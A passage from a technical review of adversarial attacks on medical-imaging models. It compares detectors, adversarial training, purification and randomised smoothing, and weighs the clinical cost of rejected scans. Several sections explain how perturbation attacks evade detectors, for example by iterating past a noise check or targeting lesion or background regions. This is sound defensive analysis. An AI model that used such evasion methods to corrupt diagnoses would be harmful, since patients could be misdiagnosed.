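| | PGD | 100.00 | 99.52 | 100.00 | 99.91 |
| | CW | 100.00 | 99.20 | 99.99 | 99.95 |
| **Chest X-ray** | FGSM | 99.29 | 78.40 | 99.97 | 87.63 |
| | BIM | 100.00 | 96.92 | 100.00 | 96.35 |
| | PGD | 100.00 | 95.20 | 100.00 | 92.07 |
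| | CW | 100.00 | 96.74 | 100.00 | 99.16 |
| **Skin** | FGSM | 100.00 | 64.83 | 98.65 | 86.53 |
| | BIM | 100.00 | 95.37 | 99.77 | 89.27 |
| | PGD | 100.00 | 92.72 | 99.48 | 95.45 |
| | CW | 100.00 | 95.90 | 99.78 | 93.92 |

The paper's headline figure of more than 98% holds for kernel density and the unrounded features. LID does much worse on FGSM, where its 64.83% on skin images isn't far above chance. The skin results are also the least certain, because that test set had only 107 images before the group removed the misdiagnosed ones.

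The group also trained detectors on FGSM or PGD alone, tested them on the other three attacks, and reported an AUC of 100% in every case. But the training and test data came from the same underlying images, so every clean test image had already appeared in training, labelled as clean. On skin images, a detector trained on PGD even scored higher on FGSM (100%) than one trained on FGSM and tested on new images (98.65%), most likely because it had memorised the images. We can therefore infer little from these results about how well a detector would catch an unfamiliar attack on a new patient's scan.

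To explain why attacks on medical images leave such clear traces, Ma and colleagues point to maps of the image regions that most influence the model's output. In their medical examples, the attack shifts the most influential region from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, whereas in their example of a cat, it shifts only from the ear to the face. Clean medical images also activate only a small part of the network's internal map, so any extra activity stands out.

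This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few example images. A more direct test would be to confine the perturbation to the lesion and see whether detection gets harder. The paper suggests that such an attack might fool both the model and the detector, and the attack in *LatAtk* concentrates on lesion areas. Ma's attackers knew everything about the diagnostic model but did not know about the detectors, and they did not try to keep the features looking normal.

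All the AUCs in the table also come from a single perturbation budget. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) varied the budget in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. They trained models to recognise cancer in lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, then built five detectors. Two were networks that took the whole image as input, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121. The other three were a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), which used features extracted by a DenseNet-121.

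All five detectors learned from BIM attacks. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on a mixture of clean scans and new BIM-perturbed scans, at budgets of 0.004 and 0.008. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Detector | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
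| DenseNet | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6 | 92.3 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 95.3 |
| Random forest | 81.2 | 89.1 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 97.9 |
| SVM | 86.9 | 91.4 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.1 |

Smaller perturbations were almost always harder to detect, and the best detector depended on the type of scan. ResNet was perfect on mammograms, but it did slightly worse than logistic regression on MRI scans with the smaller perturbations.

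Joel and colleagues' MRI results fit poorly with their reassurance that perturbations small enough to escape detection also do less damage to the diagnosis. PGD with a budget of 0.004 cut the MRI model's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.65%, yet the DenseNet detector correctly classified only 80.5% of a mix of clean and perturbed scans. If all the detector's errors were missed attacks, about 39% of the perturbed scans got through. The real share could be lower, because the paper doesn't separate missed attacks from false rejections.

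The perturbation budget also matters during training. Detectors trained on small perturbations were better at catching small ones, but below a certain size the differences were too faint to learn from. A developer therefore has to guess the attacker's budget as well as the attack. Detectors trained only on BIM also worked against FGSM and PGD, but all three attacks follow the same gradient, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. As in Ma's study, the attacker knew the diagnostic model's parameters and did not take the detector into account.

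Both studies attacked classifiers. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) attacks an earlier step, in which a network turns the scanner's raw measurements into an image. A perturbation of the measurements can make the network draw structures that aren't there. Older reconstruction methods should not have this problem, so a natural check is whether their image differs from the network's more than usual. In the paper's tests, standard measures of image similarity gave a noticeable sign of the attack in just one combination of dataset and network, even though the attack was not designed to evade the check. Detection is therefore easy for standard attacks on classifiers, provided the perturbation budget isn't too small and the developer picks the right detector, but not for all medical attacks, even when the attacker ignores the detector.

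The same paper does not train a neural network as a detector, arguing that attackers have adapted to such detectors so often that good results would only create "a false sense of security".

### Adding noise to see whether the diagnosis holds

A detector can also test how stable the model's prediction is. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add a little random noise to the scan and run the diagnostic model again. They argue that the noise should hardly change the prediction on a clean scan, but on an adversarial scan it should disrupt the attacker's pattern and move the prediction back towards the original diagnosis. The size of the change is the suspicion score. They repeat the test with eight random noise samples and take the median, so that one unusual sample doesn't determine the result.

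Their standard threshold is

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where t stands for the changes in prediction that noise causes on clean scans. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the mean, so the detector should reject roughly 5% of clean scans. In the experiments, the average was 3.0%. The detector needs no second network, and the threshold needs no perturbed scans. Choosing the noise level is another matter. The researchers tried five levels, from 0.01 to 0.05, apparently on the same test scans that they used to report the results, and settled on 0.03 as the best compromise. The best level for each model and type of scan ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 for most attacks.

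The weighted-sum example above does not explain why this works. There, an attack turned a lead of 2 for pneumothorax into a deficit of 0.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would typically shift that deficit by about 0.015, far too little to change the wrong diagnosis. The detector must therefore depend on how real networks differ from weighted sums. Perhaps the perturbed scan lies in a small region of inputs where the model gives the wrong answer, and even random noise tends to move it out.

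Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested three diagnostic models on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. They attacked the models with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that will flip the answer. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the perturbed scans. Its weakest result was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs, with 4.6% of clean scans rejected. They also tried a Mahalanobis detector and report, without giving figures, that it was less accurate and rejected more clean scans.

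The researchers discarded every scan that the model had misdiagnosed before the attack and every scan on which the attack failed, which probably improved the detector's results. FGSM, for instance, flipped only 71% of diagnoses. Ignoring failed attacks is defensible because they do no harm, but the resulting detection rate doesn't cover all perturbed scans. When the researchers included every chest X-ray in the test set for one model, the detector caught 86.1% of the perturbed scans and rejected 3.0% of the clean ones, with a threshold they had chosen by hand. Detection rose to 98.0% when they counted only the 429 of 624 X-rays that the model had diagnosed correctly and with high confidence. Most of the misses were therefore X-rays that the model had misdiagnosed or diagnosed with low confidence even before the attack.

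The other choice was to stop each attack as soon as the diagnosis flipped. This leaves the perturbed scan just past the boundary between two diagnoses, where a small disturbance may be enough to restore the original one. Ma's group ran BIM for 40 steps and PGD and CW for 20, so their attacks could keep raising the loss long after the diagnosis had changed. The extra steps would tend to push a scan's features further from those of clean scans, making the scan easier to catch with a density detector, but they should also make the wrong diagnosis harder to reverse with noise. Each detector may therefore have been tested on the kind of attack that suits it. The Mahalanobis detector's poor performance on barely flipped scans fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

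Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody could craft an attack adapted to their detector, but they did not try to craft one. Their attacker had full access to the diagnostic model but did not use the detector. An attacker who knew about the noise could keep altering the scan until the model gave the wrong diagnosis even with the noise.

### Detectors for vision-language models

All the medical detectors above protect models with a fixed task, such as choosing between a few diagnoses. Vision-language models link images with text, and some can answer open questions about a scan. Detectors for these models need different measurements, because there may be no short list of diagnoses from which to calculate a density or a change in probability.

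Researchers have started to build detectors for adversarial images. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) was trained on PGD attacks and, without retraining, still separated clean from perturbed images well against CW and three other attacks. The paper also tests an attacker who knows about the detector, which Ma's group, Joel's group and the noise study did not do. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) also designed their detector in *MirrorCheck* with such attackers in mind, and intended it to work with many different models.

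However, the tests in *Response Profiles* used small everyday photographs from standard research collections, so the results may not carry over to scans. If Ma's explanation is right, detection could be easier on scans, because an attack would draw the model's focus away from the lesion. The attack on medical vision-language models in *When Background Matters* (2026) could be used to test this. It perturbs only parts of the scan with no diagnostic value and deliberately steers the model's attention there, to produce a wrong but believable diagnosis. If Ma is right, such scans should be among the easiest to flag.

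## Training a model to diagnose perturbed scans correctly

Developers who want a robust classifier mostly use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the right diagnosis for each perturbed scan. Purification and randomised smoothing instead change the scan before the model diagnoses it. Purification tries to remove the perturbation, and randomised smoothing adds random noise to mask it.

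### How adversarial training works

Whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss on the scans as they are, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the worst perturbed version of each scan:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section, with δ as the perturbation, and the minimum outside is the developer's problem. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution with an attack such as PGD.

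Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, give the procedure in detail. With brightness running from 0 to 1, it goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 64 scans and their correct diagnoses.
2. Move every pixel by 0.0025 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that is now more than 0.005 from its original value, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
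4. Compute the loss on the clean scans and on the perturbed ones, using the original diagnoses for both, and add the two.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the total, then take the next batch.

The attack has to start over on every batch, because the perturbations that fool a model change as its parameters change. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) instead attacked a finished model, retrained it on the perturbed images and repeated the cycle, but the model became no more robust.

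A little algebra shows what the training does to the model. For a small budget, the loss on the worst perturbed scan is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\|_1$$

The second term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's sensitivities to each pixel. Adversarial training reduces this sum. Suppose training halved each pixel's sensitivity in the earlier weighted-sum example, from 0.002 to 0.001, and left the lead at 2. The same attack would then reduce the lead by only 1.3, and the model would still report a pneumothorax, with a probability of 67%.

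Keeping the lead at 2 is the hard part, because some of the evidence for a diagnosis may be faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and a model that ignores faint changes can't make full use of them.

### What it costs

Step 4 needs a correct diagnosis for every training scan, and robust models generally need more scans than ordinary models to reach the same accuracy. Expert labels are expensive, so Li, Pan and Zhu used a semi-supervised version that also learns from unlabelled scans.

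Ordinary training runs each scan forwards and backwards through the model once per update. Han's procedure does this 12 times, with ten runs for the attack, one for the clean scan and one for the perturbed scan. Going through the group's 191,027 chest X-rays once therefore takes about 2.3 million runs. The trained model reads a scan as quickly as one trained the ordinary way.

The third drawback is lower accuracy on clean scans, and the amount of training data affects how much is lost. Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on three datasets: the chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, and 6,691 patches of lung CT. Adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC for clean scans on the two small datasets, MRI and CT, but the drop was smaller on the X-rays. They also found that, after adversarial training, the first 35 layers (about 65% of the network) carried nearly the same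 information as one another, so the model was in effect shallower.

Their remedy was dual batch normalisation. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature according to its usual average and spread. Perturbed scans produce different averages and spreads, so a single set of layers has to compromise. Han's group gave the network two sets, one for clean scans and one for perturbed scans, and shared all the other parameters:

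$$\min_{\theta',\gamma,\gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta',\gamma;\,x,y) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta',\gamma';\,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here γ and γ′ are the parameters of the two sets of normalisation layers, and θ′ is the remaining parameters. With this design, the group found no significant difference in AUC, sensitivity or specificity between the adversarially trained models and ordinary ones.

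That result is weaker than it sounds. The main X-ray test set had only 202 scans, and differences counted as significant only if p was below 0.001, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the robust model came close to the ordinary one but was slightly worse at diagnosing an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. It also struggled with pneumonia, which is present in only 2.4% of the training X-rays.

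A more basic problem with using dual normalisation in a clinic is that each scan has to go through one of the two sets of layers, and nobody knows in advance which scans are perturbed. Sending every scan through the perturbed set would provide the robustness but probably bring back the loss of accuracy, because the preserved accuracy comes from the clean set. Choosing the right set for each scan would require a detector.

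As a side benefit, adversarial training improved the maps showing which pixels most influenced each model. Six radiologists rated these maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. Even the highest average was below 3, the rating for a partial match with the disease.

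### How well it works on medical images

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on microscope images of tumours. One task was to tell apart three types of kidney cancer, and the other two types of stomach cancer. They trained on patients from a public archive, 897 for the kidney task and 191 for the stomach task, and tested on 249 patients per task from hospitals in Aachen and Bern. They compared ResNet, a convolutional network that builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

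The table shows the average AUC over five runs, on clean images and under PGD attacks at three budgets. Adversarial training used PGD at the largest of these budgets.

| Task and network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidney, ResNet** | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| **Kidney, transformer** | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
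| | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| **Stomach, ResNet** | Ordinary | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| | Adversarial | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

For kidney cancer, adversarial training almost removed the effect of the attack and barely reduced performance on clean images. For stomach cancer, a harder task with fewer training patients, it raised the AUC under the strongest attack from 0.000 to 0.595, which is still not much better than guessing. Dual normalisation did not make ResNet more robust on the kidney task.

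These budgets are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in Han's study, 0.0015 is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Ma's group used a budget of one full step, and Han trained against perturbations slightly larger than that.

The ordinary transformer was far more robust than the ordinary ResNet, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that transformers are inherently robust and that pathology products should rely on them. But on the kidney task, the adversarially trained ResNet outperformed the ordinary transformer at all three budgets, so changing the architecture helped less than adversarial training did.

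Later work casts more doubt on inherent robustness. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested models that recognise malaria parasites in images of blood cells. Their main model was a Swin transformer, which relates image patches within small windows. They compressed it for mobile devices by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers, which reduced its accuracy on clean images slightly, from 98.01% to 97.90%. They used no adversarial training because they wanted to know whether compression and architecture were enough to protect the model.

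The compressed model kept 68% accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack, compared with 15% for the uncompressed version. Under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.03, the compressed model, a standard vision transformer and a small convolutional network all fell to 0%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the attack had reversed every diagnosis.

The FGSM result was a case of gradient masking. A single gradient step can miss nearby damaging perturbations that an attack can still find by recalculating the gradient at each step. The attackers also computed their gradients on the uncompressed version, so the single step targeted a slightly different model. Perturbations made on the small convolutional network transferred poorly, leaving the compressed transformer with 81% accuracy. The budget of 0.03 is nominally 20 times the largest in the table above, so the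 two studies don't contradict each other. Transformers may resist very small perturbations better than convolutional networks do, but changing pixels by a few brightness levels is enough to defeat them.

The CT study by Balli and colleagues provides more encouraging evidence for adversarial training. Their model is a "model observer", which stands in for human readers when a hospital decides how much radiation a type of scan needs. It predicts how confidently a person would spot a faint object in a CT image, and where the object is. The group used 30,000 images of a plastic test object containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, and trained the model equally on clean and perturbed images.

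The CW attack changed the model's confidence rating in 52% of cases before adversarial training and in 7% afterwards. With added training against attacks on the location, the figure was 13%. Performance on clean images showed no statistically significant change and stayed close to that of human readers.

The drop is large, but the attack may have been weak. This version of CW has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works, so it normally succeeds against almost any undefended model, but here it failed nearly half the time. The model produces a single score, which the group had to divide into four classes to run the attack, and this may have weakened it. Images of a plastic test object are also much more uniform than scans of patients. An attack success rate of 7% doesn't mean a robust accuracy of 93%, because the model also makes mistakes on unperturbed images.

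### Cleaning the scan first

Purification leaves the diagnostic model alone. A separate step, ψ, processes every scan before the model receives it. Dong and colleagues write the aim as:

$$\min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\psi(x+\delta)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards a correct diagnosis of the perturbed scan after cleanup. The second, with weight λ, rewards a correct diagnosis of an unperturbed scan after the same cleanup. A hospital could put this cleanup step in front of a product it can't retrain, and the step might work against attacks its designers didn't anticipate.

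Cleaning a scan can also remove signs of disease. Dong and colleagues point out that the regions that decide a medical diagnosis often take up only a few pixels. Suppose the cleaning step replaces each pixel with the average of the 5 by 5 block around it. A perturbation that alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 from pixel to pixel shrinks to a magnitude of 0.0008. But a lesion that covers 2 by 2 pixels also loses 84% of its contrast with its surroundings, which falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the model may miss it even on an unperturbed scan.

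Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on tissue images. They used a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, against their own universal noise pattern. It restored most of the lost accuracy but blurred the images. They expressed the blur as an equivalent drop in the microscope's numerical aperture, a measure of how much detail a lens can resolve. Their three filters cut it to 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. In green light, a lens with an aperture of 0.025 can separate two points only if they are at least about 14 micrometres apart, which is more than the width of most cell nuclei.

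The filter also failed against an attacker who expected it. When the group included the filter in calculating the noise pattern, accuracy fell substantially on all seven models.

The paper also tested one defence inside the model, "robustness tokens", which are extra trained inputs that a transformer processes along with the image patches. The tokens hardly affected accuracy on clean images. Under attack, they raised accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4% on the model used to compute the noise, and lowered it from 48.7% to 10.0% on another model.

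Newer methods clean the model's internal representation of the image instead of the pixels. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested two of them on CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. They adapted it to medical images by federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans. Neither defence requires any retraining:

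- CLIPure nudges the embedding of each image towards values that are more typical of clean images.
- Test-time counter-attack (TTC) adds a small perturbation of its own, to push the embedding away from where the attacker left it.

TTC does this only if the embedding hardly moves when random noise is added, which its inventors regard as a sign of attack. The noise detector by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska relies on the opposite assumption. Their attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, while Fime's PGD attack ran for ten steps. Both assumptions could therefore hold for different attacks, and an attacker can choose when to stop.

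The table gives the accuracy in per cent under PGD for models that the group trained with FedAvg, the standard method of federated learning.

| Images | ε | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organs on CT** | 0.01 | 77.0 | 21.0 | 73.8 |
| | 0.03 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| | 0.05 | 49.1 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
| **Bowel tissue** | 0.01 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| | 0.03 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.6 |
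| | 0.05 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 19.2 |
| **Kidney cells** | 0.01 | 3.7 | 32.1 | 3.7 |
| | 0.03 | 0.4 | 32.1 | 0.4 |
| | 0.05 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the effects of attacks, but their results support this only in some cases. On CT images, TTC did far more damage than the attack it was meant to counter. CLIPure made little difference at the smaller budgets and none on kidney cells. TTC's apparent success on kidney cells is suspicious because its accuracy was 32.07% under every attack at every strength, as it would be if the model gave the same answer for every image.

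TTC also slows each diagnosis by a factor of about 1.2, and CLIPure by about 1.8. None of the attacks were designed to get around these defences, so even the modest gains may not hold against attacks that are.

### Smoothing with noise, and what it guarantees

The results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the diagnostic model on all of them and returns the most common diagnosis. The noise for each pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

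Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common diagnosis, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no perturbation smaller than R can change the outcome of the vote, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is the certified radius.

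The proof rests on overlap. The noisy copies of a scan form a cloud around it, and perturbing the scan shifts the whole cloud. After a small shift, the new cloud still largely coincides with the old one, so most of the votes have to stay the same. Suppose σ is 0.25, and 90% of the copies show a pneumothorax while 10% show "no finding". A shift of 0.2 can reduce the 90% to no less than 68%. The majority can disappear only when the shift reaches

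$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32$$

This radius is a Euclidean distance: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. The budgets in the rest of this section limit the largest change to any single pixel, and the two measures behave very differently. A greyscale scan of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. If an attacker moves each one by just 1/255, the distance is

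$$\sqrt{50{,}176} \times \frac{1}{255} = \frac{224}{255} \approx 0.88$$

The certificate therefore doesn't cover the attack that Ma's group used, even though that attack changes each pixel by a single brightness level. The attack might still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. The certificate covers only about a third of a brightness level per pixel if the attacker spreads the change over the whole scan, but up to 8 levels per pixel if the attacker alters only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels.

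Enlarging the radius to 0.88 is difficult. With 90% agreement, σ would have to be 0.69, and noise that strong would hide most of what the scan shows. With σ at 0.25, about 99.98% of the noisy copies would have to agree. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence would require running the model on roughly 31,000 noisy copies of one scan and getting the same diagnosis every time. Larger scans need an even larger radius, since the same one-level change moves a 512 by 512 image a distance of 2.0.

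Even a noise level of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so small lesions are at risk, as they are in purification. Developers usually train the model on noisy scans to limit the damage. The certificate guarantees only that the diagnosis stays the same, so if the vote on the clean scan is wrong, the system certifies the wrong diagnosis. When the vote is too close to settle, the standard procedure gives no diagnosis, which in practice is a rejection.

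### What a robust classifier still gets wrong

Adversarial training protects a model up to roughly the budget its developers chose. In the CT study, single-step attacks almost never succeeded after adversarial training at budgets up to 0.01, but they succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1. Before the training, their success rate peaked at about 75%. In the pathology study, training against a budget of 0.0015 gave the two main models no protection at 0.1. PGD attacks of that size changed 64% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 72% of the adversarially trained one's. They changed 61% of the transformer's answers with or without the training. A budget of 0.1 is close to what a person can see, but many attackers could go unnoticed using a budget between 0.0015 and 0.1.

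The success of adversarial training depends on the kind of change to the scan as well as its size. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used only PGD for adversarial training, but their models also resisted other attacks that add small amounts of noise. AutoAttack, which combines several methods, changed 49% of the ordinary ResNet's answers at a budget of 0.0015, but only 7% after adversarial training. Although the researchers warn that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack, these results suggest that the requirement is less strict.

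Adversarial training had mixed results against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. At its middle setting, AdvDrop changed 68% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 76% of the adversarially trained one's. Adversarial training also raised the figure for the transformer, from 45% to 64%, but lowered it for BiT, a larger convolutional network, from 68% to 50%. Learning to ignore added noise may have made the ResNet and the transformer rely more on the detail that AdvDrop removes. A developer can't assume that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another.

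The clinic gets no warning when a robust classifier fails. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained ResNet for stomach cancer had an AUC of 0.595 but still assigned a cancer type to every patient.

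## Working out what a rejected scan costs the clinic

When a detector rejects a scan, somebody else has to make the diagnosis. A radiologist may be able to do that in less than a minute, or the patient may need to visit a hospital and never go. A detector's value to a clinic depends largely on which of these is closer to what usually happens there.

### Where a rejected scan can go

A clinic can fetch the original file, scan the patient again, ask a clinician to read the rejected scan, or refer the patient elsewhere.

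Fetching the original takes little effort if the clinic has a copy from before the alteration. If someone altered the scan between the PACS and the model, the PACS still holds the clean version. But an attacker who gets in ahead of the PACS, as Mirsky's group did, could ensure that it receives only the perturbed version. The clinic would then have to retrieve the image from the scanner's workstation, if it is still there. Comparing the two files is the most direct way to check whether anyone changed the scan. If they match, the rejection was probably false, but the detector will reject the same file again, so someone still has to read the scan.

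The drawbacks of repeating a scan depend on its type. A new photograph of the retina takes moments, but a new X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. A patient who has gone home also has to come back. Repeating the scan is pointless if an intruder is still in the network and can alter the new one too.

The best evidence on repeats comes from systems that reject images for poor quality. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an autonomous model, approved by the FDA that year, that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff at ten primary care sites could see from its quality check within seconds whether their photographs were good enough. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, but 24% needed at least three retries, and the same share needed drops to widen their pupils.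 Only 33 of 852 patients (4%) ended up without a result.

Retakes would probably clear fewer of a detector's false rejections. A retake can be sharper, but it shows the same rare disease and comes from the same unfamiliar camera. If the disease or the camera set off the detector the first time, the retake will too.

### Screening with radiologists on hand

In BreastScreen Norway, two radiologists read every mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) calculates how much time the programme would save by replacing one of the two with a model. Half of the readings took 25 seconds or less, and the average was 41 seconds. Allowing one minute per reading, the paper calculates a saving of 3.3 working years of radiologist time for the 247,118 examinations in 2024.

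A detector that rejects 5% of clean mammograms would reject about 12,400 a year. If a second radiologist read each of these, as happens today, the women would notice no change and the extra work would take 206 hours, or 0.16 of a working year. The programme would therefore keep 95% of its saving.

If the programme instead called all these women back, the recalls would take 9.8 working years of radiologists' time, about three times what the model saved. This assumes 60 minutes per recall, which is what Norwegian breast centres schedule. It is an upper estimate, because the 60 minutes cover a full assessment of a suspicious finding and a simple repeat mammogram would need less. But Hovda and colleagues calculate that even a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than the model saves. A screening programme with its own radiologists should therefore have them read rejected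 scans before it recalls anyone.

### Emergency triage

Some emergency departments might use a model only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, so a rejection creates no extra reading, but the system then has no basis for placing the patient in the queue.

In a hypothetical department, 30 X-rays are waiting and each takes four minutes to read. A rejected X-ray sent to the back of the queue waits two hours. If it goes to the front, the radiologist reads it next and every other patient waits four minutes longer. Sending rejected X-rays to the front is therefore safer, provided there are few of them. An attacker could defeat this rule by causing many rejections.

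Repeating the X-ray makes little sense here because it delays treatment and adds radiation, and a radiologist can read the existing image. Staff can look for the original file afterwards to find out whether the hospital has an intruder.

### Clinics without a specialist

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's model for diabetic eye disease. Without the model, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got a reply within one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually heard back in days, occasionally in hours. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*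 that the model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

But the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had to take them in poor light. The clinics told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of eye-screening systems in clinical use, reports rejection rates from 3% to 24%, so this rate was high but not exceptional.

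Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aims to screen 60% of them each year. If a detector rejected 5% of clean photographs and the clinics referred every affected patient, the specialists would receive 135,000 referrals a year, or 675 each.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial with 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. A rejection costs almost nothing extra under that arrangement, but only because the programme already pays a specialist to check every image.

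Remote review should work even better for detectors than for quality checks. A specialist may also be unable to read a dark photograph that a quality check rejects, but a scan that a detector rejects usually looks normal. Even quality checks reject many readable images. In one study covered by *Barriers and Enablers*, the AI called 36% of images ungradable, while the ophthalmologist called only 16% ungradable. In *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model*, the AI rejected images of one eye in 11 of 231 patients, but the human grader disagreed.

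The worst outcome of a referral is that the patient doesn't go. Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, screened 390 people aged 60 or over in Punjab, India. They referred 159 to the district hospital because the model found disease or couldn't grade the images. A month later, only 23 (14.5%) had gone. The COVID-19 pandemic probably accounts for some of this, but interviews also pointed to cost, logistics and limited knowledge of the disease.

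A rejection also deprives patients of a prompt result, and patients who get one are more likely to follow up. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral if they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% if they had to wait for a human grader. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports a larger difference among young people with diabetes. All of those who could have an automated eye examination during their diabetes appointment completed one, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral. A patient whose scan the system rejects is in much the same position as the patients who had to wait.

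A clinic also cannot assume that patients whose scans are rejected are healthy. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, 10 of the 33 patients without a result (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the patients who got one. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a 50% rate of significant eye disease among patients with ungradable images.

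### How well clinicians do after a rejection

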